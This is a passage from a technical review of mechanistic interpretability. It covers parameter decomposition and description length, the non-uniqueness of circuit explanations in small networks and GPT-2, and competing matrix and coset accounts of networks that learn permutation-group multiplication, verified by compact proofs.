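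Their ideal measure of the description length for one input is a sum over the components it uses:

Σ (log₂ *C* + α × rank)

Here *C* is the number of components, log₂ *C* is the number of bits needed to name one, and α is the number of bits counted for each unit of rank. If the network always uses two rank-one components together, describing them separately takes 2 log₂ *C* + 2α bits, while merging them saves one name. A high α therefore favours small components. If α is zero, the shortest description treats the entire network as one component. The formula is hard to optimise directly, so Braun and colleagues trained the components with approximations to it.

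Braun and colleagues also identified a way to cheat. Someone could train an unrelated small network for each task, call these networks components, and add one more component so that they all sum to the original network's parameters. Each input would then need only one component, but none of the components would describe the original network's mechanisms. To prevent this, Braun and colleagues require that the unused components can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. They couldn't check every combination, so they estimated each component's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the parameters.

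The method worked on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. In one network that used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, it recovered components for the individual functions even though the functions shared neurons. Some components also contained part of a second function. The method was sensitive to its settings, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation this takes by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict the importance of every subcomponent on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. It penalises both changes in the output and high importance, so a subcomponent is rated important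 only if the output depends on it. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

All subcomponents have the same rank, so in Braun and colleagues' formula, using fewer of them always takes fewer bits. But a mechanism may consist of several subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues left open how to group them when nobody knows the right answer. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with induction heads, and found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small.

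In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete small language model with 67 million weights, decomposing all 24 weight matrices in its four layers. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Besides removing subcomponents at random, they searched for the most damaging removals. They also added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is used, because a single rank-one subcomponent can combine unrelated mechanisms.

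When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents predicted to matter, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that range after roughly a tenth of its training. When they searched briefly for damaging removals, the ones they found changed the outputs moderately, but a search eight times as long found removals that changed them drastically. Some supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter in combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't be desirable. They also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one subcomponent by hand, which is some evidence that the subcomponents are useful.

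Naming 205 subcomponents out of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits in a simple code, not counting their contents. Together, the subcomponents in use contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million weights in the original matrices. The decomposition therefore greatly shortens the list of parts a reader has to consult for one token, but it doesn't make the network as a whole much smaller. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this issue in a section heading, where they ask what kind of description researchers should minimise.

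### Structure, behaviour and two kinds of cost

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that covers both SAEs and weight decompositions. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, but the main ideas can be explained without it.

A network's structure can be described separately from its behaviour. The structure is a diagram of boxes connected by wires, and the behaviour is what the boxes compute. A network that identifies animals and their colours might have one box for each task, or a single box for both, and give the same answers either way.

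A researcher can explain the network by labelling each box in the diagram, or by working out what each box computes and describing that. Gauderis and colleagues require both methods to give the same explanation. If the diagram labels a box "colour" but the box responds to ears and tails, the explanation fails. A description of the network's overall behaviour offers only behavioural faithfulness.

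The framework also requires each box's explanation to be faithful, meaning that a reader can rebuild the box's function from it to within a chosen error. Agreement alone would allow the label "a mathematical function", which is correct for every box. Researchers can measure the error on ordinary inputs or under interventions. Gauderis and colleagues say that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the parts are exact, but small errors can grow as they pass through a network. An error of 0.01 that doubled in each of ten later layers would end up above 10.

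Among explanations that are faithful enough, the framework prefers the least complex. It divides complexity into two costs:

- Representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function of each box. Researchers can calculate it once they have chosen a code.
- Interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to translate those functions into concepts that people understand. It depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and abilities, so it remains subjective.

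Gauderis and colleagues calculate the representation cost of a made-up classifier with 64 inputs and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. A diagram with a single box takes 2,096 bits. One with separate boxes for animals and colours, but an unnecessary connection between them, takes 1,824. Removing that connection also removes eight weights and reduces the total to 1,744.

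They say that the exact bit counts matter less than the direction of the change. That holds for the last step, which removes both weights and wiring. But if each box or wire took 55 bits or more to describe, the single box would have a shorter description than the diagram with the unnecessary connection. Whether splitting a box counts as progress can therefore depend on the choice of code.

Under the parsimony criterion, a new diagram of the same network, called a refinement, should be accepted if it reduces representation cost by at least as much as it increases interpretation cost. Removing the unnecessary connection saves 80 bits, so the change is worthwhile unless the new parts take more than 80 extra bits to translate. Gauderis and colleagues assume that they take no extra bits, which is plausible when the change separates animals from colours. In a real network, a more compact set of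 parts might be much harder to understand, and there is no agreed way to measure the difference in bits.

Their solution is to choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people tend to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks diagrams in the same order as their interpretation costs, every refinement that saves bits meets the criterion. But checking that the two orders match would require some way to compare interpretation costs, so choosing the code is still a subjective judgement.

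The proposal is theoretical, and Gauderis and colleagues don't test it on a trained network. They also acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person.

### Can people understand the parts?

Minimising description length is a good way to find readable explanations only if people can understand the patterns that make a network compressible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this sort of assumption explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences with "implicit explanatory knowledge" within some class of complexity, a class that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They offer no argument that either form is true.

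The alternative is that networks rely heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not understand even with good explanations, enough time, and tools to make up for their limited memory. Other concepts in a network may be unfamiliar but learnable with that help. If most of a network's important behaviour depended on alien concepts, a method could compress the network successfully and still produce nothing a person could use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against the weak form should lead mechanistic interpretability researchers to consider changing direction.

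The conjecture matters less to people who only want to control a known behaviour than to those looking for dangers nobody has thought of. Even the weak form might not be enough to find such dangers, because they could lie in the part of the behaviour that people don't understand. A compact decomposition could still help computers check one another's work, even if people couldn't read it.

Evidence against explanatory optimism is harder to identify. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable code, the lack of a successful compression would show that a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, but the search may have missed one. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues' model lost accuracy when they kept only the important subcomponents, which could reflect an imperfect method as easily as a remainder that can't be understood. Length is also an imperfect measure of understandability,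 since a list of a million unrelated facts can't be compressed much even though every entry is easy to understand.

Defenders of the conjecture, as stated, could explain away almost any failure by saying that researchers haven't yet found the right explanation, or that the network belongs to a different class of complexity. To test it, someone would have to specify a network, a measure of "most" of its behaviour, and how much time and help the human readers get. The strongest evidence against the conjecture would be a decomposition that lets a computer accurately predict the effects of new interventions, while people given the same decomposition and every reasonable aid still can't say what its parts do.

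## When several explanations fit the same network

Even a short, understandable explanation may not be the only one that fits a network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine its value. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria and fits the evidence.

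*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* borrowed the term from statistics to ask whether interpretability's own criteria guarantee a single explanation. It calls two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place one algorithm in different parts of the network. Descriptions at two of Marr's levels do not count as incompatible, because they simplify the network in different ways.

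### Faithful, complete and minimal

Researchers who look for circuits often judge them by the three criteria that Wang and colleagues introduced: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A complete circuit *C* stays close to the whole network when both lose the same components *K*, and faithfulness is the special case in which neither loses anything. Minimality requires that for every component *v* in the circuit there is some set *K* of other components for which

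|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|

is large. Here *F* is the average logit difference, and *C* \ *K* is the circuit without *K*. A component can therefore count even if it makes a difference only after others have gone.

Wang and colleagues explain why they need faithfulness, completeness and minimality by imagining a network with two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, that run in parallel. Either circuit can do the task alone. *C*₁ is therefore faithful, but it isn't complete, because removing all of it leaves nothing of the proposed circuit while the network still succeeds using *C*₂. Only the two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, because each component of *C*₁ becomes necessary once *C*₂ is gone.

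A search for the smallest faithful circuit would return either *C*₁ or *C*₂, with no reason to prefer one. Requiring completeness removes this ambiguity but conflicts with the preference for small circuits, because a complete circuit must be larger.

Completeness is also hard to check, because the number of possible sets *K* grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit that chooses between Mary and John by removing random sets of heads and whole classes of heads, and the circuit and the network still performed similarly. But when they searched for the sets that made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, but even random removals showed that it was incomplete.

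### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough to test every candidate circuit. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and computes XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. To find explanations, the researchers listed every circuit that made no errors and interpreted its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each had an IIA of 100%.

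| Part of the explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Circuit | 85 circuits with no errors |
| Interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 consistent sets of logic gates per circuit, on average |
| Algorithm | Both candidates had perfect alignments |
| Location of the algorithms | 159 perfect minimal alignments across the two |

One circuit can have many interpretations because a neuron can carry more information than a single logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are on. If a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, but with a cutoff of 1.5 it computes AND. Each label is correct for its cutoff, but they lead to different algorithms.

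The researchers then varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer. As that number rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits without errors in its last few layers alone.

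These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The search counted every circuit that made no errors, without testing for completeness or minimality, so a circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection counted as two explanations. XOR also needs only two hidden neurons, so these networks have plenty of spare capacity. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to about four gates. But idle connections can't explain why two different algorithms both got perfect scores.

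### How the test changes the task

Nobody can list every candidate circuit in a language model, so researchers rely on faithfulness scores, which depend on how they run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe six choices:

1. How finely to divide the network.
2. Whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths.
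3. What to put in place of the original values.
4. Which token positions to change.
5. Whether to destroy a signal or restore it.
6. Whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. If researchers replace activations outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to identify the name, but if they use zeros, it also has to supply the grammar. In another design, researchers run the network on an altered sentence and restore the original activations inside the circuit. Information from the original sentence can then spread through connections that aren't part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues concluded that faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

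A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit derived from sentences in which the names appear in the order Mary, John, John. Its faithfulness was low on both orders tested, but it was higher on sentences with the order John, Mary, John (0.20) than on sentences with the original order (−0.12).

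### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. Their method learns which connections between components to keep and sets the rest to zero. After it finds one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. For the sentences about Mary and John, the first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared 96 connections, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

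Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model, each able to support the task independently, but one of their results doesn't fit this well. When they removed the first circuit from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. In Wang and colleagues' imaginary network, the second circuit would have taken over. Here, the second circuit either needs some of the 96 shared connections or works only when the rest of the network is silent.

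The researchers also ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 connections, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 alone still gave the right name more than 90% of the time, so the circuits do share a working core. They then searched within the 11 and found three connections that reached 86.7%. These lead from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head, then to the output.

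The head seems to be head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had already studied. It lowers the score of whichever name it attends to, so in the intact network it works against the right answer. This may explain how three connections could be enough. In the tiny circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every word so far. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a way that the full network doesn't. Researchers could check this by measuring where the head attends when the other connections are set to zero.

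Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full network left its accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. If the three worked as a chain, removing one should have done as much damage as removing two. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, no circuit for the whole task exceeded 80% accuracy, though they still found good circuits for each order of the names separately.

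### Different connections, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with different connections compute different things. In their task, a model reads a string of unrelated words, later sees the beginning of the string again, and has to give the next word. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers drew words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control condition. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. With three sets of examples per condition and five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, they obtained 75 circuits.

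The circuits looked specialised. Average overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, ranged from about 0.8 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands.

Further tests suggested the opposite. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. These additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. This shared core contained most of the heads that copy repeated sequences, including the induction heads.

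Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the method can distinguish two mechanisms when they exist.

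Some of the other evidence is weaker. The researchers swapped activations between frequency bands and found an IIA of at least 0.94 in all but the smallest model. But these results come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was always late in the network. A swap that late may transfer a nearly finished answer without showing that the earlier steps were the same. The circuits also weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones.

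### Varying the analyst's choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts studying the same network and task would reach the same conclusion, as they would need to if companies filed such explanations with regulators. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the altered sentences, the measure of success, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations tried on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

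A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers do most of the work and how large the circuit is. If *n*_*c* of the *N* circuits lead to statement *c*, the chance that two of them lead to different statements is

1 − Σ *n*_*c*(*n*_*c* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement was about the circuits' size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Among random circuits compared the same way, 38.2% of pairs disagreed. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections.

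Mahale argues that these circuits, unlike Bayat Makou and colleagues', are not interchangeable. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits agree on an example if both get it right or both get it wrong. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples on average, but kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

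### Whether the two studies conflict

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a kappa near zero doesn't show that two circuits use different mechanisms. If two circuits each get 95% of examples right and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples but have a kappa of zero. Both could be copies of one mechanism that pruning has damaged in different places.

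Bayat Makou and colleagues report a similar measure without correcting for chance. In all but the smallest model, their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Average accuracy in those models ranged from 88% to 96%, so circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92% of examples. The two studies may well have found the same thing on this measure. The case for a shared mechanism in the Pythia models depends on the tests of transfer and the shared core, which Mahale did not run.

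The studies also differed in how accurate their circuits were. The circuits in the larger Pythia models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, while Mahale's pool included some that were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two names. A circuit that can't do the task isn't interchangeable with one that can. Mahale's results therefore show that reasonable analysts can reach contradictory conclusions, at least for one model and one task, but not that equally accurate circuits contain different mechanisms. Testing that would require selecting the accurate circuits from Mahale's pool and checking whether parts of one can stand in for parts of another.

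### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

The "Lion King" demonstration from the debate over neurons as units prompted Yavuz to examine non-uniqueness in groups of neurons. The test questions take two steps. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" leads first to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had on the first-step question alone. In three models with one to two billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

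Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes just one was. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the right answer had a small lead. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases with leads of less than 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with larger leads. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

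Separate subsets don't have to mean separate mechanisms. Suppose four neurons each reduce the right answer's lead by 2 logits. If the lead is 3, any two of them will change the answer, so there are six smallest subsets, some with no neurons in common. If the lead is 7, all four are needed, so there is only one smallest subset, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases. Yavuz's measurements fit this picture fairly well, since adding the neurons' separate effects and scaling the total down slightly accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Saying that the neurons' effects add up may therefore be a better explanation than any list of sufficient neurons.

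Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why comparing chosen neurons with random ones isn't enough to establish what the chosen neurons do. In a small model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other countries hardly changed anything. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular country.

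### Comparing explanations by what they allow

If many circuits can fit one explanation, it may be better to compare explanations by the sets of networks that fit them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call a network that fits an explanation an implementation of it. They consider two explanations equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

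By this definition, the two rules for choosing between Mary and John are not equivalent, even if some network fits both, because another network could look for the subject of the last clause without checking whether any name is repeated. When one network fits two explanations, their sets of implementations overlap but need not be identical. The definition works only with restricted alignment maps, since otherwise almost any successful network would fit any algorithm.

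Nobody can list all the implementations of an explanation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, without stating what either explanation is:

1. Take two networks and identify the components that don't matter for the task.
2. Change some of those components to make variants of each network. The variants should still have the same explanation as the original.
3. Check whether each network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other.
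4. Repeat. If a network's own variant is closer only about half the time, the score is near 1, and the two networks probably share an explanation. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged only 0.01, so the score can also show roughly how different two algorithms are.

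They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that circuits were consistent within each family but differed between them. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

The method has two weaknesses. Step 1 needs a circuit to determine which components don't matter, so its result depends on how the circuit is found, which is itself disputed. Similar activations can also be weak evidence of similar explanations. Sun and Toneva prove an upper limit on how far apart two explanations can be, which depends on both how similar the activations are and how varied each explanation's implementations are. If an explanation is so vague that very different networks fit it, similar activations are little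 help in judging whether two networks share a more specific one.

### Which claims survive

Non-uniqueness most clearly undermines the claim that a behaviour has a single circuit, which phrases such as "the circuit for indirect object identification" imply. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should present a circuit as one valid way of producing the behaviour, though they still regard circuits as meaningful and causally relevant. Even this may overstate what some circuits show. If the three-connection circuit works by spreading one head's attention evenly, it shows what GPT-2's parts can do in isolation, which may not be what they do in the whole network.

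Another response is that lists of connections are too detailed. The Pythia results support this, because the circuits differ in their connections but share a core that copies repeated sequences. Describing the heads and their roles instead removes most of the disagreement. This does not work for the two XOR algorithms, which have little in common beyond computing XOR. A description vague enough to cover both would only restate the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

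Stricter criteria can also help. When Chen and colleagues used another discovery method and required circuits to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 0.06 to 0.34. If an explanation must be complete, two parallel circuits are parts of one explanation rather than competing explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests going further and requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, with a causal justification for anything it leaves out. The paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation would probably not be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. No published criterion has yet been shown to leave exactly one explanation of a language model's behaviour.

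The remaining response is that several explanations can be true at once. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this to classical mechanics, which gives the same predictions whether it is formulated with Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The response is plausible for a neuron that fits both OR and AND, because each label describes part of what the neuron does. It is less plausible when two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, since at least one must be wrong. Finding such an intervention is therefore more useful than counting the explanations that have passed tests so far.

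Uniqueness matters more for some purposes than for others. Removing a dangerous ability, for example, requires knowing every route to it, and a faithful circuit may be only one. For research that compares circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting at least three under the same conditions, keeping the connections that appear in most of them, and testing each circuit under every condition. This takes a lot of computing time even for small models. Their main 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

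## How rival explanations of algebra networks were compared

The best-documented dispute between mechanistic explanations concerns small networks that solve a problem from algebra. Two teams trained networks of the same design on the same task and proposed different algorithms to explain how the networks solved it. A third team then worked out how the two explanations fit together and used mathematical proofs to test its own explanation against them.

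### Composing permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging things, such as swapping the first two objects in a row of five. Five objects have 120 permutations. These form a group, called S₅, because carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation in the set, and each permutation has an inverse that undoes it. The network receives two permutations, *x* and *y*, and has to output their product *xy*, which means *y* followed by *x*. There are 120² = 14,400 possible pairs.

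The network has one hidden layer. Its score for a candidate answer *z* is

score(*z*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*z*) ReLU(*l*ᵢ(*x*) + *r*ᵢ(*y*)) + bias(*z*)

Each neuron *i* has three lists of 120 numbers: *l*ᵢ for the left input, *r*ᵢ for the right input and *u*ᵢ for the output. The neuron adds its numbers for *x* and *y*, replaces a negative sum with zero, and uses the result to raise or lower the score of every candidate. To explain the network, researchers must find the pattern in these lists and show why the right answer gets the highest score.

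### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the permutations. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, which are the ones that don't break down into smaller ones. The simplest useful one is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Another, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

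1. Convert *x* and *y* into matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*xy*).
3. For each candidate *z*, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of *z*, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is largest when *z* = *xy*.

With the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore gets 4, an answer one swap away from it gets 2, and one that sends every object to the wrong place gets −1.

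In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. They also recovered the matrices ρ(*xy*) from the hidden layer almost exactly. For the neurons tied to the standard representation, ρ(*xy*) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in activations, but removing it raised the network's loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts for ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*) made no difference.

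Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons' input lists contained only a few distinct values. These values corresponded to cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) divides the whole group into. For example, the 24 permutations that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup. Its cosets divide all 120 permutations into five blocks of 24, according to where they send that object.

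One neuron might use cosets to test whether *xy* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose *y* moves that object to place *k*, and *x* moves whatever is in place *m* to place 1. Then *xy* makes the move only if *k* = *m*. The neuron gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value of *k* from the value of *m*. If *k* is 2 and *m* is 1, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, so the neuron is active and counts against every permutation that makes this move. If *k* = *m*, the result is zero. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places would be enough to identify any permutation.

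A single neuron misses some cases. If *k* is 1 and *m* is 2, the difference is −2, which ReLU turns into zero, the same output as if the product had made the move. Stander and colleagues thought other neurons with different values made up for this.

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions. If the network relies on the two numbers cancelling, reversing the sign of both should do no harm, but reversing only one should severely reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. They also expected replacing ReLU with the absolute value to help, because negative sums would then count too. This change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement they argued the matrix account doesn't predict.

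The two teams disagreed about whether the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that it did, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also pointed out that S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two accounts can't be the same theory in different words. But the network's scores couldn't be used to tell which account was right. In the example, two permutations share a coset whenever they send the same object to the same place, so counting shared cosets ranks the candidates exactly as the trace of the standard representation does.

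### How the neurons combine

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described single neurons correctly. In every network they examined, each neuron's lists came from a single irreducible representation and were nearly constant on cosets. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how ReLU could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account didn't determine which values a neuron should give its cosets or what its output weights should be, and it ignored the bias.

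The new account starts with a set of vectors that the representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. For permutations of four objects, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, because every rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron moves corners onto corners. For five objects, the standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from it, *b* and *b*′, and all the neurons in a circuit share one further vector, *a*:

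*l*(*x*) = *b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a*,  *r*(*y*) = −*a*ᵀρ(*y*)*b*′,  *u*(*z*) = −*b*ᵀρ(*z*)*b*′

Five vectors make 25 ordered pairs, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the earlier example can be read as the positions of the five vectors along the direction *a*.

Sharing *a* solves the problem of missed cases. Apart from a constant, the score of a candidate *z* is minus the total activation of the five neurons that test the moves *z* makes. All five give zero if *z* is right. If *z* is wrong, their sums before ReLU are differences between the five values and the same values in another order. These differences add up to zero but aren't all zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the score. For instance, if *z* is wrong only because it exchanges the places valued 4 and 2, the differences include 2 and −2, and its score is 2 points below that of the right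 answer. If the neurons used unrelated values, a wrong answer could have only negative differences and tie with the right one.

The account also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Across 50 training runs, networks had learned the standard representation much more often than another representation whose matrices were also 4×4. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest ρ-set for the other representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one. The ranking of all the representations by how often networks learned them matched their ranking by the size of their smallest ρ-set, but not by the size of their matrices. By the criteria discussed earlier, unifying separate findings in this way counts in the account's favour.

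### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't have been using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction as before. They wanted a stricter test than interventions, so they used compact proofs, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

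In this method, researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false. A program that always returns 0% meets this requirement, as does one that tries every input and returns the exact accuracy. A good explanation identifies calculations that the program can skip, so the program can get close to the exact figure with much less computation. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the program must assume the worst case. A record of the program's run, together with an argument that the program is sound, is a formal proof of the bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method therefore scores an explanation's accuracy by how tight the bound is, and its simplicity by how long the proof is.

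Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attended more to larger numbers and copied what they attended to. The table gives the average bounds for three kinds of proof.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
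| The full explanation (best bound) | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needed about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound was less than five percentage points lower. The third needed even less computation, but its bound was much weaker because the explanation only approximates what the networks do. Some of the proofs that needed the least computation made the simplifying assumption that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs generally gave better bounds for networks that fitted this assumption more closely, even when the amount of computation was the same.

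### The test on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and applied the method to each. Their program works as follows:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the ideal network's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the ideal network's.
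4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is greater than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

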